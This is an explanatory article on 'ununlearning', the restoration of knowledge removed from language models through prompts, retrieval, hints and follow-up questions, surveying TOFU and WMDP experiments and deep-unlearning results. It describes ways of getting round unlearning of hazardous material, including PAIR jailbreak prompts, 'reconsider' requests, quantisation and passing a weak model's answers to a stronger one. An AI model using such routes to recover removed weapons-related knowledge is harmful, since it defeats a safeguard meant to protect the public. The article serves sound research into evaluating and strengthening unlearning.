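# Ununlearning: can prompts, long contexts and retrieval restore knowledge removed from a language model?

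## What is ununlearning?

Ununlearning is the return of knowledge to a language model through text it reads during use, after the developer has removed that knowledge or kept it out of the training data. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the term in a short paper, *UnUnlearning* (June 2024). It plays on machine unlearning, or simply unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. Unlearning alters the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed during use, while ununlearning works through the prompt without changing them.

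Shumailov and colleagues count any information available to the model as knowledge. Some of it is in the weights, which is why a model can name the river that runs through Paris without looking it up. Some is in the prompt, as when a user pastes in a lease and asks about the notice period. The rest is in a document store or on the web until software fetches a passage and adds it to the prompt. Unlearning removes information only from the weights, so the same fact may still be in a user's notes or on a public web page.

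### Removing knowledge from the weights

Developers train language models on more text than anyone could screen beforehand. As a result, a model may recite somebody's social security number or passages from a Harry Potter novel, and an assistant for biologists could help someone build a weapon. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, give all of these as grounds for unlearning, and they read European and Californian privacy law as requiring companies to delete personal information from training data on request. What has to be removed depends on the reason. A privacy or copyright request usually points to particular documents, whereas a developer worried about weapons wants to remove a whole subject and may not be able to list the documents that taught it.

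The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data on which the model should keep its performance. Exact unlearning must produce the same distribution of models as retraining without the forget set. The definition compares distributions because training is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples. Retraining from scratch meets this standard by definition, but a single training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027). Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the weights of the trained model, which costs far less but doesn't guarantee the same distribution.

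Data filtering removes the material before training. If the filter catches everything, the developer gets what exact unlearning is meant to produce, a model that has never seen the material. But the developer has to know in advance what to look for.

A few approximate methods recur in the experiments. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse: ordinary training lowers the model's error on a text, and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set. The push does not weaken once the answer has gone, so the model soon starts to produce gibberish, a failure that Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. Their own method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), treats each answer in the forget set as the rejected half of a comparison between two answers, with no preferred half. For a question $x$ with answer $y$ the loss is

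$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model now gives the answer, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the probability that the original model gave it, and $\beta$ a positive constant. As the answer becomes improbable the ratio approaches zero and the push fades with it. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

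UNDIAL changes the target word probabilities for the forget set and trains the model towards them. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) regard this as gentler than penalising the old answer. ELM (erasure of language memory), the method from *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024), compares the model's predictions after a prefix that suggests an expert with those after a prefix that suggests a novice. It then trains the model to avoid the words characteristic of the expert.

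Representation misdirection (RMU) acts on activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text. On hazardous text, training pushes the activations at a chosen layer towards a random direction and makes them larger, so that later layers can make little use of them. On harmless text, it keeps the activations close to their original values. Circuit breaking also works on activations. It trains the model to turn activations that would lead to harmful output away from their original direction, so that the answer becomes incoherent before it is complete.

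All of these methods target what the model outputs or how it processes certain text, and none directly measures whether the information has left the weights. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), who developed RMU, acknowledge in *The WMDP Benchmark* that it may obscure knowledge more than remove it, because it changes only three layers.

### Two test beds

Most experiments on ununlearning use one of two benchmarks. One is TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which consists of facts about 200 invented authors. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each author, based on attributes the researchers had fixed beforehand, such as birthplace, year of birth, genre and the parents' occupations. Because the authors are invented, a model cannot have learned about them in its original training, and the researchers know exactly where it learned each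 fact. They train a model further on all 4,000 pairs, then try to remove what it learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

For comparison they train another copy on the remaining authors only. This copy shows how a model behaves when it has really never seen the forget set, and the unlearned model ought to behave like it. To compare the two, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio for every question $q$:

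$$R=\frac{\text{average of } P(\hat a|q)^{1/|\hat a|} \text{ over five wrong answers } \hat a}{P(\tilde a|q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the right answer, and the exponents correct for the length of each answer in tokens. A small ratio means that the model still gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, even if it no longer writes the right answer out. A statistical test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) then compares the ratios from the unlearned model with those from the copy that was never trained on the invented authors, and its p-value is the measure of forgetting. If the p-value is below 0.05, the two models are distinguishable. A higher value means that the test found no difference, which doesn't prove that there is none. A separate score measures how well the unlearned model still answers questions about the other invented authors, real authors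 and general facts.

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto test bed for unlearning in language models. TOFU is a clean test because the model learns about each author from only twenty questions, during a short period of extra training. This is also its weakness, because the model does not store that knowledge in the way it stores knowledge of a subject spread over thousands of documents. Maini and colleagues had a narrower case in mind, a private person mentioned in a single Wikipedia article, and TOFU imitates that case fairly closely.

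WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, covers the other kind of removal. It contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing dangerous instructions, Li and colleagues wrote proxy questions about knowledge that precedes, borders on or forms a component of what a weapon-maker would need, and had experts remove anything sensitive. For biology and cybersecurity, they also supply papers and documents on the same topics, which serve as the forget set. The unlearning method therefore does not use the questions and has to remove the subject using related material. Ordinary encyclopaedia text from the Wikitext collection serves as the retain set, as it still does in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026). A second benchmark, MMLU, uses examination questions on many academic subjects to measure how much general knowledge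 the model keeps.

Each WMDP question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%, and a score a point or two above that means little. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%. Li and colleagues infer that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to be of much help with a weapon. They do not infer that a model with a high score could help, because a model may answer separate questions without being able to put the steps together. WMDP also has no counterpart to TOFU's comparison copy. When an unlearned model regains some of its score, researchers usually have no model that never learned the subject to compare it with, so they cannot tell how much of the gain the prompt alone explains.

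### Knowledge that arrives with the prompt

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on both the model's weights and the text it is processing. In-context learning is the model's use of instructions, facts or examples in that text, without any change to its weights. For example, if a prompt defines an invented word, the model can then use it correctly even though the word never appeared in its training data. The context window, the largest number of tokens the model can process at once, limits how much information it can use this way. The developer's instructions, the conversation so far, pasted documents and worked examples must all fit in that window.

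Retrieval means fetching text from a document store or the web and placing it in the model's context. The model processes a retrieved page much as it would a page the user pasted in, but with retrieval the user doesn't need to have the page or even know that it exists.

The usual tests on TOFU and WMDP are closed-book, meaning the model answers from its weights alone. In an open-book test, the prompt also includes a passage that contains the answer. Peng and colleagues ran TOFU both ways. They call an unlearned model's ability to use the removed information when the prompt supplies it "contextual utility", and they want models to keep it. After a developer removes someone's personal records from a model, that person may still want to paste in the records and ask about them. A model that can't answer those questions has lost more than the developer meant to remove.

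### The definition

Shumailov and colleagues look at the same ability from the side of a developer who does not want the model to perform some task at all, and they leave the privacy use of unlearning aside. Let $M$ be the original model, $\hat X$ the knowledge that the developer forbids, and $\hat M$ the model after unlearning. Ununlearning succeeds when some added text makes the unlearned model answer as the original did:

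$$M(\hat X)\approx \hat M(\text{prompt}+\hat X).$$

They define ununlearning as a process that uses in-context learning to give a model knowledge that its developer had removed or that it had never learned. Because the definition includes knowledge the model never learned, it also applies to data filtering and exact unlearning, which they argue do not prevent ununlearning either.

They call the definition informal, and it does not specify how close the two sets of answers must be. If the model never learned the knowledge, there is also no original $M$ to compare it with, unless we imagine an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data. The larger gap is that the definition places no restriction on the prompt. A prompt that contains the complete answer satisfies the definition, and so does a five-word prompt that happens to bring out knowledge left in the model, although the two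 cases have very different implications for the unlearning method.

### Supply, reactivation and derivation

Suppose a model has learned the profile of Tomas Verhelling, an invented author like those in TOFU. He writes sea mysteries and was born in Ghent, the son of a piano tuner. The developer then makes the model unlearn this profile, and when a user asks where Verhelling was born, the model no longer gives the right city.

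The user can write "Tomas Verhelling was born in Ghent" at the top of the prompt and ask again. This is supply, meaning that the context states the knowledge and the model only has to read it. A model whose training data never mentioned Verhelling would do just as well.

The user can also remind the model of the author without revealing the city. The prompt mentions the sea mysteries and the piano tuner, then repeats the question. Nothing in it points to Ghent over any other city. If the model now answers "Ghent", and similar prompts work for too many other authors to be luck, the answers must have come from the weights. This is reactivation, in which the context triggers knowledge that unlearning left in place.

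Derivation falls between these two. The model infers the removed knowledge from facts it kept and facts it was given. For example, the prompt may say that Verhelling was born in the capital of the Belgian province of East Flanders, without naming the city. The model can work out that the capital is Ghent because it has kept its general knowledge of Belgium. A model never trained on anything about Verhelling could also do this if it had learned the capitals of Belgium's provinces.

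Only reactivation shows that the removal was incomplete. Supply and derivation succeed even on a model that retains no trace of the author, so their success is not evidence of a trace. Diamant and colleagues write that no method should be able to recover something a model has truly unlearned, and that a successful recovery shows the knowledge was only suppressed. That rule is sound for prompts that only remind the model of what it learned, but too strong for prompts in general, because a prompt can contain the answer.

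The researchers were aware of this danger. One attack they tried on WMDP was PAIR, in which another language model writes and rewrites the prompt until the target complies. Some of PAIR's prompts stated the answer outright, and the researchers managed to screen these out. Others contained indirect clues that pushed the target towards the right option. The researchers found no reliable way to prevent this, so they dropped PAIR from the final evaluation.

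Multiple-choice questions are especially vulnerable to such clues because the right answer is among the options. A hint that rules out two of the four options raises a guesser's accuracy from 25% to 50%, even if the model's weights hold none of the material. The cleanest check is to give the same prompt to a model that never learned the material. If that model improves as much as the unlearned one, the prompt explains the gain, but if the unlearned model improves more, it probably retained something. TOFU allows this check because it has such a model for comparison.

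Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can also restore removed knowledge, but it does not count as ununlearning because it changes the weights. It requires access to the weights or to a developer's service that lets customers train the model. The change lasts beyond the conversation, so a fine-tuned model can name Verhelling's birthplace a week later when the prompt contains only the question. Ununlearning requires only the ability to write a prompt or put a document where the model will read it, and its effect ends when that text leaves the context window.

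## Why might even perfect removal fail to prevent it?

A prompt can supply a fact to any model that can read the prompt, however thoroughly the developer removed that fact. Shumailov and colleagues argue that even after perfect removal, a model can also derive the forbidden knowledge if a prompt defines the forbidden thing. Their argument is conceptual and they report no experiment, so the claim depends on whether its premises are true.

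### Cats, tigers and zebras

The argument treats knowledge as a small logical system. Axioms are the simplest facts a model has, and theorems are concepts that combine them. The example has six axioms: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is big and striped is a tiger, and anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

Suppose a developer forbids all reasoning about tigers and removes the concept perfectly. The model no longer links the word "tiger" to a big striped cat, but it retains the concept of a cat, and it retains "big" and "striped" because both are needed to describe zebras. When a user writes that a tiger is a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. For example, it can infer that a tiger has a tail, since cats have tails.

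To stop this, the developer would have to remove something that the definition of a tiger relies on. Without "big" or "striped", the model can't understand the definition, but it can't recognise a zebra either. Removing "cat" erases the model's knowledge of cats and does little to stop the user, who can define a cat from ears, eyes and a tail. If the developer removes one of those as well, the user can no longer teach the model what a cat is. "Gallops" is the only axiom not needed to define a tiger, so removing it would destroy the model's knowledge of zebras without affecting tigers.

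A model trained without any mention of tigers is, by definition, the best result that unlearning can achieve. If even that model can reason about tigers after reading a definition, better unlearning methods will not solve the problem, so Shumailov and colleagues want developers to filter queries and answers as well. They also claim that imperfect unlearning can only make the problem worse, which is doubtful because an approximate method can remove too much. RMU, for instance, disrupts the way a model processes text on the forbidden subject, including a definition in the prompt. The damaged model might therefore resist ununlearning better than one never trained on the subject.

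Shumailov and colleagues' other example is closer to what developers worry about. The developer removes every use of the word for an explosive device, but a user describes the device under another name, and the model works out the rest from its knowledge of chemistry. They say this works only if the model has kept enough of that knowledge, and they accept that models cannot solve every task perfectly from a description.

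These qualifications matter because the two examples differ. In the toy world, the definition of a tiger is all there is to know about tigers, so a user who supplies it has supplied everything. A definition of a device describes what the device does but not how to make one, which may be hard to derive. The tiger example therefore shows that a definition can restore a concept, but not how much else the model can derive from it.

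### Can a developer remove the simpler facts too?

Research on "deep unlearning" measures what is lost by removing the facts from which a model, or its user, could deduce a forbidden one. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with invented people. A developer wants to remove from a model the fact that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. The model still contains the facts that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, and under the benchmark's rules the removed fact follows from these two.

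Let $K$ be the facts the model knew, $U$ the facts that the developer removed and $R$ a set of logical rules. The deductive closure $\Omega(K\setminus U, R)$ contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them under the rules. The model has deeply unlearned a fact $k$ if

$$k\notin\Omega(K\setminus U,R).$$

Usually, a developer could block the deduction by removing any of several different sets of facts. Wu and colleagues call such a set minimal if keeping even one of its facts would make the deduction possible again. For some family relationships, a minimal set contains more than ten facts.

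Researchers trained four models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, then tried to remove single relationships with four unlearning methods. Gradient ascent could remove a target fact alone with little loss of other facts. Deep unlearning also requires removing enough related facts that the model can't deduce the target from what remains. There can be several minimal sets of facts to remove, so recall is the share removed from whichever set the method covered best. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model kept. No method reached 0.8 on both measures with any model. When recall had to be at least 0.8, the best combination, gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, kept 77% of the other facts. That is a heavy loss for removing one relationship, but families are an unusually hard case because 48 rules connect these relationships and each relationship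 implies several others.

Facts about the real world connect more loosely. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still knows that it has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. They took 200 facts per model from YAGO3-10, a database built largely from Wikipedia. After unlearning, they collected the related facts that the model still affirmed and had a stronger model, GPT-o4-mini, rate how well these supported the target fact. Counting these related facts reduced the measured effect of unlearning by at least 20% in most settings. For example, the score for gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on other data fell from 0.702 to 0.534 on Qwen2.5-7B.

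Some of this support is weak. In one example, the target fact was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model retained the facts that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. These facts make the target a good guess but don't imply it. Wei and colleagues also found that methods that preserved the surrounding knowledge preserved most of the supporting facts, as the zebra example suggests.

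The most recent measurements, in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), use larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The paper compares three ways of choosing which Harry Potter facts to remove: the target fact alone, the target with every supporting fact found, or the target with a "minimum cut". The minimum cut is the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every path of inference to the target, where a fact has more weight if the model is more confident of it. The paper's effectiveness score is 1 when every path has at least one fact that the model no longer gets right.

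On Gemma, one version of NPO scored 0.387 when it removed only the targets and 0.999 when it removed all the support. But removing all the support left only about 20% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged, and with two other methods none stayed the same. The minimum cut scored 0.583 and preserved 84% of those answers. On Qwen, it scored 0.883 and preserved 89%. Scores on MMLU, the test of general academic knowledge, hardly changed in any of these runs, so most of the factual damage was close to the target. Shumailov and colleagues are right that the simpler facts serve other purposes, but how much that matters depends on which facts are nearby and whether the developer can do without them.

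However, a user can get around the minimum cut with a prompt. All three groups measured what can be deduced from the facts left in the model, but a user can add to those facts. If the developer makes the model forget who Camila's husband is, a user who knows can write his name in the prompt, and the model can make the deduction again. Removing more than the minimum does not rule out ununlearning, but it means the user has to supply more facts.

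### How much must the prompt contain?

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring this in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They chose 20 famous algorithms, or step-by-step procedures for computing tasks, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest routes through a network. For each one, they trained a model not to reveal anything about the algorithm, then gave the model a programming problem that called for it. A solution counted only if the program passed the tests within a time limit, which ruled out most slow substitutes. The model could run code, and a second copy of the model gave it feedback after each failure.

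The prompt came in three versions. The first described only the task. For Dijkstra's algorithm, it asked for the shortest paths from one starting point, with no negative distances and a stated bound on the running time. The second added a broad hint about the approach, and the third explained the method step by step in ordinary language. The figures below are the percentage of attempts that succeeded, averaged over all 20 algorithms.

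| Unlearned model | Task only | Broad hint | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

The models sometimes recovered an algorithm from the task alone. With no hint, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved the problems for Kadane's algorithm, which finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum, in 96% of attempts. But none of the three models ever recovered 9 of the 20 algorithms this way. The broad hint helped a little, and the step-by-step explanation helped much more. On Moore's voting algorithm, which finds the majority item in a list, Qwen3-4B-Thinking went from 0% with the task alone or the broad hint to 100% with the explanation. The explanation supplied the method, so the model only had to turn it into code. Even with a full explanation of Hierholzer's algorithm, which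 finds a route that uses every link in a network once, the model succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts.

These figures only roughly measure how well the models can derive the algorithm, because the unlearning was approximate. Some successes without hints may come from traces of the algorithm left in the weights, so Zhao and colleagues treat their recovery rates as an approximate upper bound on what the models can reinvent. Unlearning may also have damaged the models' ability to program anything similar, which would lower the rates. To limit this risk, the researchers left programming tasks out of the unlearning data, and the strong results with full explanations suggest that most of the skill survived.

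They also ran a test relevant to the device under another name. When they blocked words from the algorithm's name in the output of models that had unlearned nothing, recovery still dropped by 19–39%. A familiar name evidently makes knowledge in a model easier to recover, so a user who has to describe a thing without naming it may get less out of the model than the argument would lead us to expect.

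For the forbidden device, "enough context" could be anything from one sentence to a manual. The closer the prompt is to a manual, the less its user needed the model.

### Facts that nothing else implies

A model can in principle reinvent a removed algorithm, because the problem constrains the solution, but dates, names and measured values often lack such constraints. Nothing about sea mysteries implies the year in which Tomas Verhelling, the invented author from Ghent, was born. If the prompt reveals that he was born in the 1950s, a model with no trace of him and no reason to prefer any of the ten years will be right one time in ten. A prompt with enough further clues to settle the year has in effect supplied it. The argument that a model can rebuild removed knowledge from simpler facts therefore fails for isolated facts of this kind, though nobody disputes that a prompt can supply them.

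Many personal facts can be guessed from related ones. Wu and colleagues usually gave each child in their invented families the same birthplace as one of its parents, and drew its birth year from a range that depended on the mother's. Their logical rules cover only family relationships, so a birthplace never counts as deducible. But a model that retained the parents' details could still make a good guess, which may be a problem for someone who asked a developer to delete their details.

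Evidence for a fact can also be scattered across the training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance from "City 50337" to known cities, all of them at least 2,000 kilometres away. No statement named the city, which was Paris, but the distances together left only one answer. Five cities appeared under such arbitrary code names, and when asked what a code name stood for, the models gave the right city 56% of the time on average.

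This is a particular problem for data filtering. A filter that deletes every statement of a fact may leave behind the evidence for it, and the model may then infer the fact during training, before any user prompts it. Treutlein and colleagues found that models made such inferences unreliably, and thought the models of the time were unlikely to make the far more complex ones needed in safety-relevant cases.

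They also put up to 200 of the distance statements directly into GPT-3.5's prompt, without the extra training, and the model essentially failed to identify the cities. However, they did not let it write out any reasoning before it answered, and working out a position from a list of distances almost requires intermediate steps. The failure is therefore only weak evidence against ununlearning in models that reason at length.

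### Does the argument grow stronger with better models?

If derivation depends on reasoning, a removal that holds for one model may fail for a more capable one trained on the same data. The algorithm experiments support this. Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-4B-Instruct are the same size and from the same family, but only the Thinking model writes out long reasoning before it answers. Given only the task, it succeeded more than four times as often as the Instruct model, though part of that gap may reflect better general programming ability.

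More effort from the same model helped less. Without feedback, the models wrote shorter reasoning after each failure and soon stopped attempting a solution. With feedback, they kept trying and succeeded more often, but they recovered only algorithms that they had also recovered without it. The difficulty of the algorithm mattered more. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms that a programming site rated as fairly easy, and none recovered any of the six that it rated hardest. These models had between 4 and 12 billion parameters, so the much larger systems now in use might succeed where they failed.

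The reasoning can also happen outside the unlearned model. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, a small model held the facts and GPT-o4-mini drew the conclusions. An attacker could likewise ask a weak model harmless questions and give the answers to a strong one. A developer who judges a removal only by what the unlearned model can infer on its own would miss this attack.

Some researchers now include preventing inference in the goal of unlearning. For models that reason before answering, *REDaCT* (2026) defines success as preventing the forgotten information from being revealed or indirectly reconstructed in the reasoning. Larger models may also have an advantage. In the experiments on families, three of the four methods achieved deep unlearning with less damage on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters than on models of about 1.5 billion. Wu and colleagues suspect that a larger model represents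 the connections between facts better, so that removing one fact weakens the facts connected to it, but this is a guess because they tested only four models.

### Six indirect routes to one fact

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the broadest test of indirect questions in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*. Earlier benchmarks mostly used direct questions or simple chains. In one such chain, the model has unlearned that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France and is asked, with no mention of France, on which continent he held citizenship. Qian and colleagues added five other patterns from elementary logic and tried six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

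For each pattern they compare the accuracy of the unlearned model $\theta_u$ with that of the original $\theta_p$ on the same questions $Q$:

$$\text{forget quality}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_u,Q)}{\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_p,Q)}.$$

A score of 100% means that the unlearned model gets every question wrong, 0% means that unlearning changed nothing, and a negative score means that the model answers better than before. The table shows three of the eighteen combinations of method and model. The task vector method trains a copy of the model until it has memorised the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in the weights from the original model. Attention shifting trains the model to attend less to the key words of the forget set.

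| Question type | Logical form | Task vectors, Llama-3.1-8B | Gradient ascent, Qwen3-14B | Attention shifting, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | none | 59.0 | 29.3 | 5.8 |
| Chain (hypothetical syllogism) | $A\to B$ and $B\to C$, so $A\to C$ | 63.5 | 24.1 | −16.3 |
| Rule applied to a case (modus ponens) | $A\to B$ and $A$, so $B$ | 52.7 | 29.8 | −54.8 |
| Rule used backwards (modus tollens) | $A\to B$ and not $B$, so not $A$ | 27.6 | 84.0 | −43.9 |
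| Elimination (disjunctive syllogism) | $A$ or $B$, and not $A$, so $B$ | 34.9 | 7.4 | 71.0 |
| Same thing, other name (Leibniz's law) | $x=y$ and $A(x)$, so $A(y)$ | 39.8 | 25.5 | 61.5 |
| Shared property (conjunctive composition) | $x$ in $A$ and $x$ in $B$, so $x$ in both | 69.4 | 52.3 | 72.5 |

With task vectors on Llama, forgetting looks fairly good on chains, at 63.5, but poor on modus tollens, at 27.6. With gradient ascent on Qwen3-14B, unlearning suppresses modus tollens best and barely affects elimination. No pattern is the weak point in every case, so a developer who tests only direct questions and chains can easily miss one that still recovers the removed knowledge.

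Some of the low forget quality scores may reflect skill at logic more than a leak, because some questions imply their own answers. One published example of modus tollens, from the Harry Potter questions, has the premises that every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and that a certain person will not. A model that had never heard of Dumbledore could conclude that this person is not his student. Qian and colleagues have no comparison model that was never trained on the removed material, which would help separate logical skill from a leak.

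Much of the knowledge was still in the weights. Qian and colleagues also stored the unlearned models at lower numerical precision, which rounds away small changes to the weights. This alters the model, so it is not ununlearning, but it adds no facts. On Qwen3-32B after NPO, it restored about 87% of the lost answers, for both direct and indirect questions. Another attack, which only repeated the question's key words in the prompt, restored 52% of the lost answers to direct questions and 63% of those to indirect ones on Llama after gradient ascent.

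The benchmark does not settle whether perfect removal would fail, because a model that answers an indirect question correctly may have derived the answer from simpler facts, or the prompt may have reactivated knowledge that unlearning left behind. Exact unlearning would rule out reactivation, but the argument that a model can rebuild removed knowledge from simpler facts concerns only derivation. A direct test would give a model trained without the material only a definition, then ask questions that the definition does not answer. Experiments that give a filtered model the missing text instead test whether it can use information supplied to it.

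## Do hints, examples and follow-up questions bring removed knowledge back?

Hints, examples and follow-up questions can bring removed knowledge back, but the result depends on the unlearning method and the form of the prompt. In one experiment, a model that scored at chance on hazardous-biology questions got more than half of them right when asked to reconsider. In another, most unlearned models still scored at chance after seeing solved example questions, though the same models also failed on harmless questions.

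### What a test has to compare

Suppose a researcher puts five solved biology questions before each test question, and an unlearned model's accuracy rises from 25% to 35%. The examples may have triggered knowledge still in the weights. They may also have contained information that helped answer the test questions, or merely shown the model that the expected answer is a single letter.

Four comparisons help separate these explanations. The unlearned model without examples is the baseline. The original model with the same examples shows how much they help when nothing has been removed. Unrelated examples in the same format, such as sociology questions with four options, show how much the format contributes. The cleanest comparison is a model never trained on the material, but none is available for WMDP, so researchers who use that benchmark have to rely on the other three.

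The level of chance also depends on the prompt. On a four-option question, a guesser is right 25% of the time. If the researcher points out each error and the guesser picks again among the other three options, it keeps its 25% and gets a third of the rest:

$$25\%+75\%\times\tfrac{1}{3}=50\%.$$

The guesser doubled its score without knowing any biology, because being told that an answer is wrong rules out one option. If the model is instead asked to reconsider every answer, right or wrong, the request doesn't rule out any options, so a guesser's expected score stays at 25% however often it changes its answers.

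### Asking the model to try again

Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tried both kinds of follow-up on Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They used gradient ascent, NPO or RMU to unlearn the WMDP material. They ran gradient ascent and NPO alone and with one of two protections for general ability, either ordinary training on the retain set or a penalty when predictions on that set differed from the original model's.

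Each model first answered a biology question. In one condition, the researchers then told the model if its answer was wrong and asked for the correct letter. In the second, they also did not allow it to repeat its first choice. In the third, they only asked it to reconsider. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "NPO + retain" is NPO with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Model | First answer | Told of errors | Told, old choice barred | Asked to reconsider |
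|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama, original | 66.9 | 83.0 | 83.1 | 65.5 |
| Llama, NPO + retain | 25.4 | 70.9 | 70.9 | 52.8 |
| Llama, gradient ascent | 25.0 | 59.2 | 75.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama, RMU | 26.9 | 31.9 | 53.8 | 26.8 |
| Zephyr, original | 62.8 | 81.5 | 81.9 | 55.3 |
| Zephyr, NPO + retain | 25.5 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 36.6 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 32.1 | 39.8 | 55.8 | 29.2 |

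With feedback, Llama's accuracy after NPO rose from 25.4% to 70.9%, close to its original level, but random guessing with the same feedback would have reached 50%. The 52.8% accuracy after a request to reconsider is clearer evidence of reactivation, because the request gave no information about the answer and chance was still 25%. The original Llama gained nothing from reconsidering, so reconsidering doesn't help this model in general.

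The changed answers were also correct too often to be lucky guesses. The model changed its answer on 32.6% of the questions, and its score rose by 27.4 percentage points, so at least 84% of the changes must have replaced a wrong option with the right one. A model that dropped a wrong option and guessed among the other three would pick the right one a third of the time.

The effect was weaker elsewhere. Zephyr reached 36.6% after the same treatment, and only 25.1% when NPO had run without either protection. On the cybersecurity questions, the Llama model rose from 26.9% to 33.8% when asked to reconsider, but the original model had scored only 40.7% on them, so there was less to recover.

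The Llama model treated with RMU changed only 17.6% of its wrong answers when told they were wrong, which is why it scored below the guesser. A model that repeats its answer could still have the knowledge, so the condition that ruled out its earlier answer is more informative. In that condition the model scored 53.8%, while guessing from the same starting score would have given about 51%, so it showed hardly any knowledge of the right answer even when it had to choose a different one.

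However, NPO and gradient ascent had also damaged the models' general abilities. Llama's score on MMLU, the test of general academic knowledge, fell from 57.4% to 30.0% after NPO with retain-set training and to 24.8% after plain gradient ascent. Unlearning had disrupted multiple-choice answering on every subject, and the follow-up request may have restored that ability along with the biology. The correct answers still had to come from the weights, since the prompt did not contain them. But few developers would release a model that does so badly on other subjects, and one that kept its general abilities might respond differently.

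It is also unclear how much of the recovered score came from hazardous knowledge. A model that had never seen the forget set would probably score above 25% on WMDP, because knowledge of general biology helps to eliminate some of the options. Unlearning pushed these models down to chance, perhaps lower than exact unlearning would have, so part of the recovery could be ordinary biology that nobody meant to remove.

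### Does the earlier conversation matter?

Users often ask several questions in a row, so Pan and Wang also tested the models in the middle of a conversation. Each model answered five questions before the WMDP question, and a program confirmed every right answer and corrected every wrong one. The five questions came from either the hazardous-biology set or the sociology part of MMLU, and were shown either with or without their four answer options.

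| Model | No conversation | Biology, options | Biology, open | Sociology, options | Sociology, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 67.3 | 73.9 | 73.1 | 69.0 | 70.5 |
| Llama, NPO + retain | 26.4 | 30.3 | 30.5 | 31.7 | 30.0 |
| Llama, RMU | 27.2 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 28.6 | 28.0 |
| Zephyr, original | 62.5 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| Zephyr, NPO + retain | 24.9 | 33.5 | 24.7 | 27.0 | 24.7 |
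| Zephyr, RMU | 31.0 | 25.3 | 26.5 | 29.9 | 30.0 |

On Llama after NPO, all four conversations added about four or five points. Even the one about sociology helped, though it could not have supplied answers about viruses, so the subject of the conversation evidently mattered little. The original Llama gained between 2 and 7 points from the same conversations. Pan and Wang interpret the gains as suppressed knowledge resurfacing, but the evidence for that is weak because the gains are small and the model had also lost most of its MMLU score. The model may simply have become better at choosing a letter.

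The effect was somewhat stronger in Zephyr. Open questions did not improve the NPO model's score, but sociology questions with options added two points and biology questions with options added almost nine, so both format and subject mattered. The biology conversation might have supplied knowledge as well as triggered it, since the corrections contained real answers to related questions. The original Zephyr gained only four points from the same conversation, but it had less room to improve.

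The question format mattered even more when the researchers replaced the conversation with five fixed examples and their correct answers. For Llama after NPO with the penalty for departing from the original predictions, biology examples with answer options raised its score from 25.8% to 37.6%, while the same questions in open form raised it only to 26.4%. Sociology examples with options raised it to 33.6%, so about two thirds of the gain did not require biology examples.

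In fine-tuning experiments, similarity of form also restored more knowledge than similarity of subject, although fine-tuning isn't ununlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares further training on two kinds of harmless data after unlearning on TOFU. One kind has the same topic as the forget set, and the other has the same sentence structure. In one comparison after gradient ascent, data on the same topic restored nothing even after many training steps, while data with a similar structure restored the forgotten key words after a few.

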